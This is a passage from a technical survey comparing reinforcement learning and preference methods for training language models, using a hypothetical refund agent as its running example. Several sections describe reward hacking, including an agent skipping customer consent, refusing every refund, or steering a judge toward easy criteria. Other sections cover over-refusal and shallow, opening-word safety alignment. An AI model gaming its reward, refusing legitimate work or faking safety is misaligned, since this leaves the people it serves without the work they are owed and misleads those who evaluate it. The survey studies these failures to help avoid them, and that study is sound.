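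A third change in DAPO raises the upper clipping limit from the usual 0.2 to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2, so that the probability of unlikely words can rise further. With an upper limit of 0.2, a word with a probability of 1% gets no further push once it reaches 1.2%, whereas a word at 90% can rise almost to certainty. In early runs, the replies in some groups became nearly identical.

Finally, DAPO excludes from the loss any reply that reaches the length limit. This raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30% to 36%, although the same step backfired in Zhou and colleagues' PPO runs on coding. DAPO also applies a length penalty that grows from 0 at 16,384 tokens to −1 at 20,480.

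With all the changes, Qwen2.5-32B reached 50% on AIME, a gain of 20 points. The last change, discarding groups whose answers all received the same reward, added 8 points. Weighting tokens equally added only 1 but also made training steadier. The changes were added cumulatively, so each one's contribution might have been different in another order.

### GSPO and CISPO: correcting for an older policy

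PPO and GRPO compute a ratio for each token to correct for learning from a slightly older policy's replies. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that a single sampled token at each position is not enough to make this correction. They argue that the ratios instead add noise, which builds up over long replies and can make the model collapse. In their experience, even returning to an earlier checkpoint and retuning did not help after a collapse.

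The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their components, called experts, for each token. In a 48-layer Qwen3 model, each update changed about 10% of the experts used for the same reply. The token ratios therefore fluctuated sharply, and GRPO trained the model normally only if the developers forced it to reuse its earlier choice of experts.

Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) uses one ratio for the whole reply:

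s = (π(y | x) / π_old(y | x))^(1/|y|)

Here |y| is the number of tokens. If one token in a 1,000-token reply becomes 1.5 times as likely and nothing else changes, s is about 1.0004. That is already at the upper clipping limit in Zheng and colleagues' experiments, where the limits were 0.9997 and 1.0004. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as large a share of tokens as GRPO, yet it improved the model more with the same computation and did not need the experts fixed.

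The benefit may come from ignoring replies that have drifted too far, rather than from the single ratio itself. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) stopped using the ratio to weight updates but still clipped whole replies, and the learning curves with and without this weighting mostly overlapped. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) objects that one ratio obscures differences between tokens, although standard GRPO already gives every token in a reply the same advantage. For multi-turn conversations, Zheng and colleagues offer a variant that allows different advantages within a reply.

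Clipped importance-sampling policy optimisation (CISPO), which *MiniMax-M1* (2025) introduced, keeps learning from tokens that have passed the clipping limit. Suppose the refund agent has begun to promise the wrong card and corrects itself with the word "However". If the first update raises that word's probability from 1% to 1.5%, the ratio of new to old probability is 1.5. Under PPO or GRPO with a limit of 1.2, the word then contributes nothing to further updates on this batch. CISPO caps its weight at 1.2 and continues to raise its probability. The cap limits how much the word contributes to each update but not how far its probability can rise over several, so the number of updates per batch still matters.

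*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a comparison by Khatri and colleagues in which CISPO had the best long-run performance of the previous year's reinforcement learning algorithms for language models.

### Rewards without human comparisons

Like PPO, these methods work with any numerical reward, including verifiable rewards. *DAPO* gave +1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise, to avoid the hacking of reward models. It also used a language model to rewrite problems so that every answer was a whole number, which is easy to check.

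A program can check where a refund agent sent the money, whether the agent verified the customer's identity before making any change to the database, and whether a reply kept to a word limit. It cannot easily determine whether the explanation was clear, or whether the customer's "fine" meant consent. Any such gap makes reward hacking possible. Training on τ-bench results alone, for example, could teach an agent to skip asking for the customer's agreement, because the benchmark does not check for it. A reward based only on avoiding violations would be even easier to exploit, because the agent could refuse every refund or pass every customer to a person.

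The reference answers that a program uses to check replies may also be wrong. *DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) labelled mathematics problems with the model's own majority answer over five attempts, and kept the 31,209 of 39,000 problems on which at least three attempts agreed. A program that matches replies to these labels perfectly can still reward a mistake that the model often makes.

Rubric rewards cover more of what matters in dialogue. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) trained agents to pursue a goal in conversation without damaging the relationship with the other person. After each turn, a language model wrote two to four yes-or-no criteria for each of six qualities, such as progress towards the goal, tact and consistency with the conversation so far. The reward for the turn was a weighted average of the pass rates. For the refund agent, one criterion might be that the reply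 explains why the new card is impossible before offering a gift card.

These turn-by-turn scores had a correlation of 0.82 with human ratings across 497 turns. A Qwen2.5-7B agent talking with GPT-5.5 reached its goal in 52.5% of conversations without further training, 53.2% after training on the final outcome alone, and 63.3% after training on both the outcome and the turn-by-turn scores.

Rubrics can still be over-optimised, as in Yang and colleagues' runs, because a reply can meet a criterion without serving the criterion's purpose. For example, an agent might open every message by acknowledging the customer's frustration because that meets a criterion for tact.

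*SocialRL* has another possible loophole. Its judge writes and weights the criteria with the reply in view, so the policy could learn to write replies that lead the judge to choose easy criteria. A limit of 0.5 on each weight stops one quality from dominating, but does not close this loophole. A shop could reduce the risk by letting a program overrule the rubric, so that any reply sending money to a forbidden card gets no reward, however tactful it is.

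### The case for keeping a value model in dialogue

A group average is a sensible baseline when GRPO compares single replies, because every reply starts from the same conversation. It is less suitable for comparing whole conversations, which soon diverge. By the fourth turn, one customer may have accepted the original card while another is about to leave.

Suppose a conversation earns a reward of 1 if it ends well and 0 if it ends badly, and the group's average reward is 0.5. Before the agent replies, one conversation has a 90% chance of ending well and another has a 10% chance. The agent writes an unremarkable reply in each, then the first ends well and the second ends badly. An accurate value model would give the replies advantages of +0.1 and −0.1. Using the group average gives them +0.5 and −0.5, which are mostly due to what happened before the replies. Such errors cancel over many conversations,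 but they make each update noisier.

Wang and colleagues express the added variance, before GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as

Δ = Σₘ E[‖Uₘ‖² (V(sₘ₋₁) − μ₀Dₘ)²]

Uₘ is the gradient of the log-probability of the agent's turn m, and V(sₘ₋₁) is the expected future reward just before that turn. The group's substitute for V(sₘ₋₁) is μ₀Dₘ, the average reward per turn times the discounted number of turns remaining. In the example, V(sₘ₋₁) and μ₀Dₘ differ by 0.4 in both conversations.

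The result depends on an accurate value model. Errors in the value model add variance in the same way, so in the example a value model that was typically wrong by more than 0.4 would be worse than the group average. The derivation also assumes that noise from different turns is roughly uncorrelated. Longer conversations generally make both methods noisier, but the analysis does not show that GRPO's relative disadvantage must grow.

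Wang and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO using the same reward. PPO reached the goal in 63.3% of conversations and GRPO in 53.4%, barely above the starting model's 52.5%. The experiment used only one 7-billion-parameter model and one conversation partner. The listed training settings include only four conversations per scenario. If the GRPO run also used four, its averages were much less precise than those from *DeepSeekMath*'s 64 replies.

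Zhu and colleagues studied an assistant that answers phone calls for its user. They trained a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B further with an error-prone reward model. GPT-4o then tested the trained models in conversation and scored them on completing the task, dealing with the caller's questions, and replying fluently and appropriately. The table shows these scores averaged over five kinds of call.

| Training | Average score |
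|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 86.3% |
| GRPO | 28.8% |
| Dr. GRPO | 56.4% |
| Reinforce++ | 83.9% |
| PPO | 85.2% |
| DVPO | 86.8% |

GRPO lost between 55 and 62 points on every kind of call, and Dr. GRPO lost at least 24. PPO stayed within 2 points of DVPO, Zhu and colleagues' proposed method, whose value model predicts a range of possible rewards instead of one number. But PPO finished slightly below the starting model and DVPO only half a point above it, so in this test a value model mainly prevented losses.

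The lack of a value model cannot fully explain GRPO's collapse, because Reinforce++ also lacks one and lost only about 2 points. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may be partly responsible. Suppose four equally good replies get noisy scores of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69. GRPO turns these into advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, as large as those for a real difference in quality. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division and lost about half as much as GRPO. GRPO did not collapse on mathematics with the noisy majority labels, where each answer was simply marked right or wrong.

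Both papers propose methods that use a value model, so neither is a neutral test of whether one is needed. Still, they give a team reason to try PPO when the reward comes late in a conversation or from an unreliable judge, provided the value model predicts rewards well. The case for a value model is much weaker for single replies that can be checked reliably.

### What open-weight models use

Recipes from late 2025 and 2026 differ more in how they use DPO than in how they use reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 7B had a DPO stage between SFT and reinforcement learning, whereas *Thomson* used DPO in place of a separate SFT stage. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) uses CISPO for reinforcement learning, which sets an upper limit on token weights but no lower limit. In mid-2025, Alibaba adopted GSPO for its latest Qwen3 models, and the published experiment applied it after a first round of fine-tuning.

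GSPO and CISPO calculate advantages from groups of replies, so neither the MiniMax nor the Qwen recipe needs PPO's value model at this stage. Omitting the value model may not work for customer service. Zheng and colleagues tested GSPO on competition mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer and the request doesn't change partway through.

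## Choosing a method: controlled comparisons of SFT, DPO, PPO and GRPO

Published comparisons of these methods contradict one another. PPO beat DPO in the best-known study from 2024. DPO did far better than GRPO in an audit from September 2026. In a set of about 240 runs, the method that did worst with a small model did best with a larger one. Differences in the data, the reward and the amount of tuning explain much of the disagreement.

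### PPO and DPO on Llama 2

Xu and colleagues wanted to explain why DPO models often led academic benchmarks while ChatGPT and Claude used PPO. Their safety experiments used SafeRLHF, a set of more than 30,000 expert comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. In each pair, the chosen reply was the more helpful one if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They trained Llama 2 7B with each method and evaluated it using scoring models released with the dataset. The table adds the SFT and PPO results to the DPO results discussed earlier. Helpfulness is measured relative to a model that the dataset's creators had trained.

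| Training | Safe replies | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from that model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| PPO from that model | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| Further SFT on safe replies, then DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Further SFT on safe replies, then four rounds of iterative DPO | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| Further SFT on safe replies, then PPO | 99.6% | +4.47 |

Iterative DPO and PPO were about equally safe when they started from the same model, but PPO was much more helpful. However, when Xu and colleagues removed every pair whose replies were both safe or both unsafe, the reward model learned only about safety. PPO's helpfulness then fell to −8.04, and the PPO-trained model often refused to answer.

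The starting model affected DPO much more than PPO. Further SFT raised DPO's safety rate by 16 points and PPO's by 0.1, though PPO had little room left to improve. Programming problems were a clearer test. Starting from a 13-billion-parameter code model, DPO solved 0.24% of problems within five attempts without SFT and 12.8% after it. PPO solved 13.8% without SFT and 15.1% after it.

The gap was smaller in ordinary dialogue. On HH-RLHF, a set of about 170,000 comparisons of assistant replies, a reward model not used in training scored SFT at 0.532, DPO at 0.611, iterative DPO at 0.678 and PPO at 0.718. GPT-4 rated PPO's replies better than the SFT model's on 58% of prompts, and DPO's better than the SFT model's on 53%. In a direct comparison on 100 prompts, PPO won 42, DPO won 30 and the rest were ties. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about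 one time in five. Human judges favoured PPO over DPO by 45% to 29%, but over iterative DPO by only 38% to 33%.

Xu and colleagues also tested what PPO needs to work well. Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in a batch to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Larger batches make each update less noisy. A moving reference model slowly follows the policy, so the KL penalty no longer ties the policy to the original SFT model. The table shows the results as these changes are added one at a time. The programming columns show the share of problems that a 34-billion-parameter code model solved within five attempts.

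| Training | Dialogue reward | Introductory programming | Competition programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| PPO with batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| With advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| With a moving reference model as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |

In dialogue, the most basic version of PPO achieved 94% of the final gain. In programming, it did less than half as well as SFT on introductory problems, and a team that tested only that version would have concluded that PPO doesn't work. Dialogue results were more sensitive to the KL penalty. Doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 cut PPO's reward from 0.718 to 0.629 and DPO's only from 0.611 to 0.597, so PPO lost most of its lead.

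DPO did badly at programming even though test cases could label the programs almost perfectly. On CodeContest, a harder set of competition problems, the success rate was 15.2% after SFT, 22.4% after PPO and 3.2% after iterative DPO. Ordinary DPO solved none of the problems and often produced meaningless code. PPO did not always improve on SFT. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it solved 29.4% of the introductory problems in the other set, compared with 30.0% for SFT.

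The models are old and small, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. The study still gives good evidence that DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs is fragile when the pairs do not match the model, but weaker evidence that PPO produces a better dialogue model.

### Data first, then the algorithm

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on 11 benchmarks and also varied the data, the reward model and the prompts. The starting model was Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 with an average score of 56.8. After DPO on each of 14 preference datasets, the average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. The best dataset, UltraFeedback, contains machine-written replies rated separately for several qualities. The worst contains votes from visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and training on it cut the safety score from 91.8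 to 58.1.

The choice of algorithm made less difference. With the same labelled data, PPO averaged 0.7 points higher than DPO across five datasets. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness and about the same in instruction-following.

PPO's average safety advantage over DPO, 2.3 points, came almost entirely from one dataset, an earlier batch of Chatbot Arena votes. PPO scored 79.4 for safety on that dataset and DPO scored 67.3. On the other four datasets, PPO was 0.2 points behind on average. PPO was therefore not safer than DPO in general, but it limited the damage from one set of bad preferences. Both methods still left the model well below the SFT model's 91.8, so better labels would have helped more than a better algorithm.

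Ivison and colleagues found that a larger reward model improved PPO training less than its test results suggested. When the reward model was tested by picking the best of 16 replies, increasing its size from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised the average gain over SFT from 5.8 points to 10.3. In PPO training, the same increase raised the overall average by only 0.6 points, mostly because accuracy on school mathematics rose from 53% to 58%.

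The choice of unlabelled prompts for PPO mattered mainly for specific skills. With mathematics prompts similar to the test questions and the 70-billion-parameter reward model, PPO raised accuracy from the SFT model's 46% to 62%. A broader mix of prompts did not improve the overall average, and in a run with Llama 3 8B it coincided with a fall in the reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6.

Ivison and colleagues conclude that data quality matters most, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. The exact order depends partly on the range of options they tested, since including a very poor dataset makes data look more important. For the refund agent, correcting preference pairs in which a labeller rewarded a friendly promise to use the wrong card should still come before switching from DPO to PPO.

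### What fresh replies contribute

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the loss from the effect of where the replies came from. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO and with three versions of DPO, whose replies were generated once at the start, by a copy of the model refreshed every few updates, or by the current model at every update. A program checked the mathematics answers, and a reward model scored the chat replies.

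| Training | Mathematics accuracy | Chat win rate, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO, replies generated once | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, refreshed at every update | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

The replies in the first DPO run were on-policy only at the start of training. Refreshing them during training improved results substantially without changing the loss. After that, neither DPO nor GRPO was clearly better. Online DPO scored higher on the chat test in the table, but GRPO scored 54.3 to online DPO's 50.4 on another chat benchmark judged by GPT-4o.

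Refreshing every 10 updates worked nearly as well as refreshing at every update and lets a team generate many replies in parallel. It still needs tuning, because Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO training diverge suddenly, and refreshing only every 100 updates was too unstable for chat. Replies also grew longer because the reward model gave longer replies higher scores, so the researchers corrected for length when choosing checkpoints. Training only on chat cut mathematics accuracy to 35.0%, well below the starting model's.

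Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, support this by citing an earlier finding that PPO restricted to a fixed dataset performs about as well as ordinary DPO. In their own chat experiments, models trained with DPO, KTO or GRPO won 1.3 to 1.6 times as often against a strong model when trained on fresh replies instead of old ones. They were able to close this gap with old replies by regularly replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and clipping the change in each token's probability.

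This worked only when the starting model already assigned the old replies a fairly high probability. Liu and colleagues explain the result with prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge probabilities, and argue that clipping imitates those misjudgements. However, they assume that people misjudge a model's replies in the same way as they misjudge bets on money. A simpler explanation may be that both changes keep training stable when the data are slightly out of date.

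SFT can also use fresh replies if the model generates answers and trains only on the correct ones, a method called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares this method with GRPO on a synthetic counting task. With the same prompts and checker, GRPO scored 8.4 to 10.9 points higher. Repeating the fine-tuning for three rounds, with new answers each time, closed only 3.2 points of the largest gap. Fresh correct answers therefore explain part of GRPO's advantage on this task. Learning from wrong answers may explain some of the rest, although it made no difference to forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments.

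### Coverage and capacity in theory

A fixed dataset can only constrain the replies it covers. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measured coverage by the largest value of

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

over all prompts and replies, assuming that the pairs come from the reference model. Global coverage requires one limit, C_global, on this ratio for every possible policy. Local coverage requires a limit, C_local, only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

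They proved that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good policy, while RLHF needs only local coverage. If ε is the average squared error of the learned reward on replies like those in the data, then, up to constant factors, the shortfalls from the best policy are at most

DPO: C_global × √ε

RLHF: C_local × √ε

The difference comes from the KL penalty, which RLHF applies to the policy's own replies. If the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the KL divergence of the best policy cannot exceed 2R/β, which is 20 when R is 1 and β is 0.1, whereas DPO has no such limit. Song and colleagues strengthened the earlier example of the agent that ends chats by showing that DPO can fail this way even when its implicit reward is accurate on the data and labellers sometimes disagree.

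The guarantee for RLHF can still be weak. Suppose the reference model ends one chat in a million. A policy that always ends the chat is a million times as likely to do so, so C_global must be at least a million. With a KL limit of 5, a policy could still end about 41% of chats, and C_local would be about 410,000. A limit of 0.01 would reduce these figures to about 0.16% and 1,600. Local coverage helps most when the policy stays very close to the reference model.

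*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that a fixed dataset is unlikely to provide enough coverage for the strongest models, though how often real datasets fall short has to be measured. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) uses the same theory to explain why PPO does better when preference data lack variety.

Song and colleagues tested a partial remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which trains on the old pairs with the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty measured on the model's fresh replies. These replies need no labels. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate on summaries from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. Some of the benefit of online training therefore comes from controlling drift, which requires no new judgements of quality.

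They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat and scored two-turn conversations out of 10. Both preference methods lowered the second-turn score from 7.89, DPO to 7.41 and HyPO to 7.75.

Besides coverage, differences between the methods can also come from limits on what the models can represent. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF and DPO under such limits, assuming unlimited data. If the reward model can represent people's preferences but the policy cannot represent the ideal behaviour, RLHF finds the best policy available. DPO may not, and training it on fresh pairs does not always help. If only the reward model is limited, DPO has the advantage because it avoids the reward model's errors. If both are limited in the same way, RLHF and ordinary DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can beat both.

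With limited data, a separate reward model can learn a simple rule from fewer comparisons than DPO. Suppose a reply has d measurable features but only k of them affect its quality. In a simplified linear example, Shi and colleagues showed that DPO's error after n comparisons is at least proportional to d/n, while the error of a reward model designed to look for a few important features is about k log(d)/n. With 1,000 features of which 5 matter, these quantities are 1,000/n and about 35/n. The refund rule is simple in this sense because it depends mainly on where the money goes. But ordinary reward-model training does not explicitly search for a short list of features, so the real advantage may be much smaller.

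### Rankings that change with model size

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, ran about 240 training runs in one codebase, using Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. All the training used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so the results bear on dialogue only indirectly. The table shows accuracy when answers must be in the required format.

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
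|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |
| GRPO | 58.0% | Not tested |

SimPO rose from last place to first, while SFT fell from second place to last. Li attributes the reversal to scale. The 7-billion-parameter runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, but LoRA made little difference in a separate test at 3 billion parameters.

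Formatting explains much of the result for the larger model. A more lenient method of extracting answers lowers SimPO's score by 4.9 points to about 80.9% and raises SFT's by 3.9 points to about 80.3%, which shrinks the gap from 9.4 points to 0.6. SimPO had mainly improved how the model presents its answers rather than how it reasons, though presentation matters if another program reads them.

The comparison with SFT also involves different data, because SFT trained the model to imitate the dataset's solutions, while the preference pairs came from the model's own attempts. A fault in the training software also made repeated runs identical. Li corrected it and repeated the main runs at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but the ranking at 7 billion parameters rests on effectively one run per method.

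Li also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with plain DPO and 19 variants, using five runs of each. No variant was significantly better than plain DPO after correction for the number of comparisons, and only SimPO was significantly worse. This is a good reason to distrust small reported gains from a new loss. However, even the best variant's 4.1-point lead over DPO was not significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful improvement. Li also used each variant's default settings, and tuning might have changed the order.

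On three general tests of science knowledge and common sense, the trained 1.5-billion-parameter models' averages differed by at most 0.47 points, and none was more than 0.3 points from the starting model's. Training on school mathematics had left these abilities almost unchanged, whichever method Li used. The methods might still give very different results on dialogue if the models were trained on it. Repeating the comparison on the refund agent's own conversations, with a model of the size the shop intends to use, would be much more informative.

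### Following the text in front of the model

A refund agent has to follow the shop's policy in the prompt, even if it learned a different rule in pretraining. Gupta and Gupta (2026) studied this ability, which they call context grounding, in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*. They took 1,089 facts that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could recall and gave the model a passage contradicting each one. Of the answers that matched either the passage or the original fact, 55.8% matched the passage.

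They then trained the model with nine recipes. Over four runs, the two GRPO recipes they repeated raised this rate by an average of 0.6 and 1.7 points. SFT on a mixture that included passages conflicting with the model's memory added 4.7 points, and DPO added 9.2. On questions like those in its training data, DPO raised the rate from 58.6% to 96.4%.

DPO had an easier task, however, because its pairs came from a dataset about such conflicts, while four of the five GRPO recipes used ordinary questions and rewarded related qualities such as correct answers and citations. GRPO did improve at what it was rewarded for, gaining 12 points on the ordinary questions. The audit therefore shows that rewarding correct answers does not necessarily teach a model to rely on the passage, but it leaves open whether GRPO can teach this. Gupta and Gupta cite other work in which reinforcement learning succeeded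 with a reward aimed directly at the use of evidence.

The fifth GRPO recipe's result is harder to explain, because the recipe rewarded the passage's answer but gained only 0.8 points in its single run. Lack of variety within groups may be part of the reason. On the training questions checked, 61% of groups were uninformative because all their replies earned the same reward. A short round of SFT made the passage's answer appear more often, but about 62% of groups were still uninformative, and GRPO then added only 0.1 points.

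Gupta and Gupta also found a pattern of internal activity, present before training, that differed depending on whether the model followed the passage or its memory. Strengthening this pattern in the untrained model reproduced 35% of DPO's gain, and suppressing it after DPO removed most of the gain. DPO seems mainly to have made the model use an ability it already had. It also made some models worse at ordinary questions, lowering a Llama model's score by 9.5 points but leaving the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score unchanged.

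### Matching the method to the conditions

Reward quality also explains why GRPO did poorly in this audit but well in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025). That paper compared GRPO and DPO using the same prompts and the same programs to check whether replies met constraints. GRPO consistently did better, and it gave its best final results when it started from a model already trained with SFT and DPO.

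Xu and colleagues' iterative DPO failed at programming, while Lanchantin and colleagues' online DPO matched GRPO at mathematics. The source of the training replies helps to explain the difference. When Xu and colleagues' model could not solve a programming problem, they used the dataset's solution as the chosen reply, so many pairs compared the dataset's program with the model's own. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped problems that their model never solved, and they generated new replies from it much more often. Programming may also have been harder for the model.

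Iterative DPO is a sensible starting point for the refund agent, with preference pairs labelled by people who know the rules. The extra resources that PPO or GRPO needs are easier to justify once the team has a reward that reliably detects the mistakes it cares about. The table gives the conditions that favour each method. Most of the evidence comes from single replies, so it is weakest for long conversations.

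| Condition | Method to try | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely produces a usable reply, but good demonstrations exist | SFT | Chu and colleagues' failed runs without SFT |
| Existing pairs directly contrast the right behaviour with the usual mistake | DPO on fixed pairs | Gupta and Gupta |
| The team has little time for tuning | DPO on fixed pairs | Xu and colleagues' tests of batch size and β |
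| The pairs no longer resemble what the model writes | DPO with fresh pairs, or PPO | Lanchantin and colleagues; Xu and colleagues |
| The policy is capable but the reward model is poor | DPO with human labels | Shi and colleagues, in theory |
| Labels are scarce and quality depends on a few features | RLHF with a separate reward model | Shi and colleagues, in theory |
| A program can check the reply, and the model sometimes succeeds | GRPO or PPO | *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*; Xu and colleagues on programming |
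| The reward arrives late in a conversation or comes from an unreliable judge | PPO with an accurate value model | Wang and colleagues; Zhu and colleagues |

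## Following instructions and refusing harmful requests after each stage

The Allen Institute for AI released checkpoints of its open Olmo 3 models after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives test scores for each checkpoint, so readers can see which stage changed the models' instruction-following and safety. The models include Instruct versions, which answer directly, and Think versions, which write out their reasoning first.

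### IFEval and IFBench

Two of the tests, IFEval and IFBench, measure how well a model follows a user's instructions. Each prompt combines an ordinary request with one or more constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit or a forbidden word. A reply that meets two of three constraints scores two-thirds if each constraint is scored separately, and zero if the prompt is scored as a whole. The program doesn't check quality, so a badly written answer of the right length can pass.

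IFBench uses constraints that differ from the familiar ones in IFEval and in most training data. It comes from *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, the earlier comparison of GRPO and DPO. The table also includes Olmo 3's overall safety score and AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares chat replies with those of another system. Higher scores are better on every measure.

| Model | Test | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
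|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| 7B Instruct | IFBench | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 |
| 7B Instruct | AlpacaEval | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| 7B Instruct | Safety | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| 7B Think | IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| 7B Think | IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
| 7B Think | AlpacaEval | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| 7B Think | Safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| 32B Think | IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 |
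| 32B Think | IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 |
| 32B Think | AlpacaEval | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |
| 32B Think | Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |

After SFT, nearly all the improvement in instruction-following came from reinforcement learning. DPO raised the Instruct model's IFEval score by 0.3 points, less than the typical run-to-run variation of about 0.9, and it made both Think models slightly worse. Its clearest effect was on chat quality as AlpacaEval measures it. DPO may still have helped indirectly, because the developers found that reinforcement learning gave larger gains after DPO than directly after SFT.

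SFT had already taught much of the skill. In a smaller experiment on an OLMo 2 model, the developers added examples of precise instructions to a general mix of 100,000 demonstrations. The IFEval score rose from 61.7 to 74.1, although a coding score fell from 23.2 to 14.6. In a similar experiment with written reasoning, IFEval rose from 35.7 to 70.4. Programs had checked many of the demonstrations and discarded replies that missed a constraint. Verifiable constraints can therefore improve a model both as a filter on demonstrations and later as a reward.

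### Transfer to new constraints and to system prompts

The Instruct model's final scores, 85.6 on IFEval and 32.3 on IFBench, suggest that much of what it learned is specific to familiar constraints. Reinforcement learning also removed a larger share of failures on IFEval than on IFBench, which supports this interpretation. The shares were 43% and 20% for the 32B Think model, and 20% and 4% for the 7B Instruct model.

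Longer training narrowed this difference. The developers continued the 32B run from 750 steps to 2,300, which raised IFEval from 89.0 to 93.8 and IFBench from 47.6 to 68.1. This removed about 44% of the failures on IFEval and 39% on IFBench, so the model also became better at meeting unfamiliar kinds of constraints. The AlpacaEval score fell by 5 points over the same steps.

A model that follows instructions in the user's message may not follow an operator's standing instructions in the system prompt. IFEval puts its constraints in the user's message, where nothing conflicts with them. The refund rule would be in the system prompt, and the agent would have to apply it even when the customer asks for something else, so a high IFEval score is weak evidence that the agent will do so. A shop could test this by putting a 60-word limit first in the customer's message, then in the system prompt,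 and finally in the system prompt while the customer asks for a long answer.

### Safety scores and an outside audit

SFT also appears to account for most of the Instruct model's safety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) explains that this model's SFT stage started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint and used about 2.2 million more examples, without reasoning traces. The safety score rose from 65.8 at the Think SFT checkpoint to 89.5 at the Instruct SFT checkpoint, a bigger change than any later stage made.

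Removing the reasoning may explain part of this difference. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested four Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. The share of unsafe answers to harmful requests was 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points higher with reasoning on at every model size, though the smallest difference could be due to chance.

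Reinforcement learning lowered the Instruct model's safety score by 2.3 points. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an earlier recipe from the same institute, reports a similar drop in the average over six safety tests, from 87.2 to 85.5 at 8 billion parameters and from 89.0 to 88.3 at 70 billion. Its reinforcement learning stage rewarded correct mathematics and precise instruction-following, neither of which preserves a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. But the Olmo 3 Think models became safer under reinforcement learning, and the longer 32B run raised the safety score from 68.8 to 83.6.

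Latif and colleagues also tested the 7B checkpoints on 1,640 harmful requests from two public benchmarks and used a Claude model to judge the answers. The table shows the percentage of answers judged unsafe.

| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct after all stages | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
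| Think after all stages | 7.6% | 15.3% |

DPO raised the unsafe rate in both branches, and reinforcement learning then lowered it on SORRY-Bench. The Instruct model's net change on that benchmark was only about four answers in 440, but its unsafe answers on AILuminate doubled, from about 58 to 118 in 1,200.

The audit's finding on DPO therefore differs from that of the Olmo 3 developers' own tests, in which DPO did no harm or helped slightly. The two evaluations used different prompts and judges. The audit also included no harmless requests, so it could not detect whether a checkpoint refused them (over-refusal). The SFT checkpoint may have looked safest partly because it refused more requests of every kind.

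### Refusals that depend on the opening words

A model can also have a high refusal rate even though safety training has changed it little. Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that safety training mostly alters the first few tokens of a reply, a weakness called shallow safety alignment. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model may learn to begin with phrases such as "I cannot" without learning to avoid harmful content in the rest of the reply.

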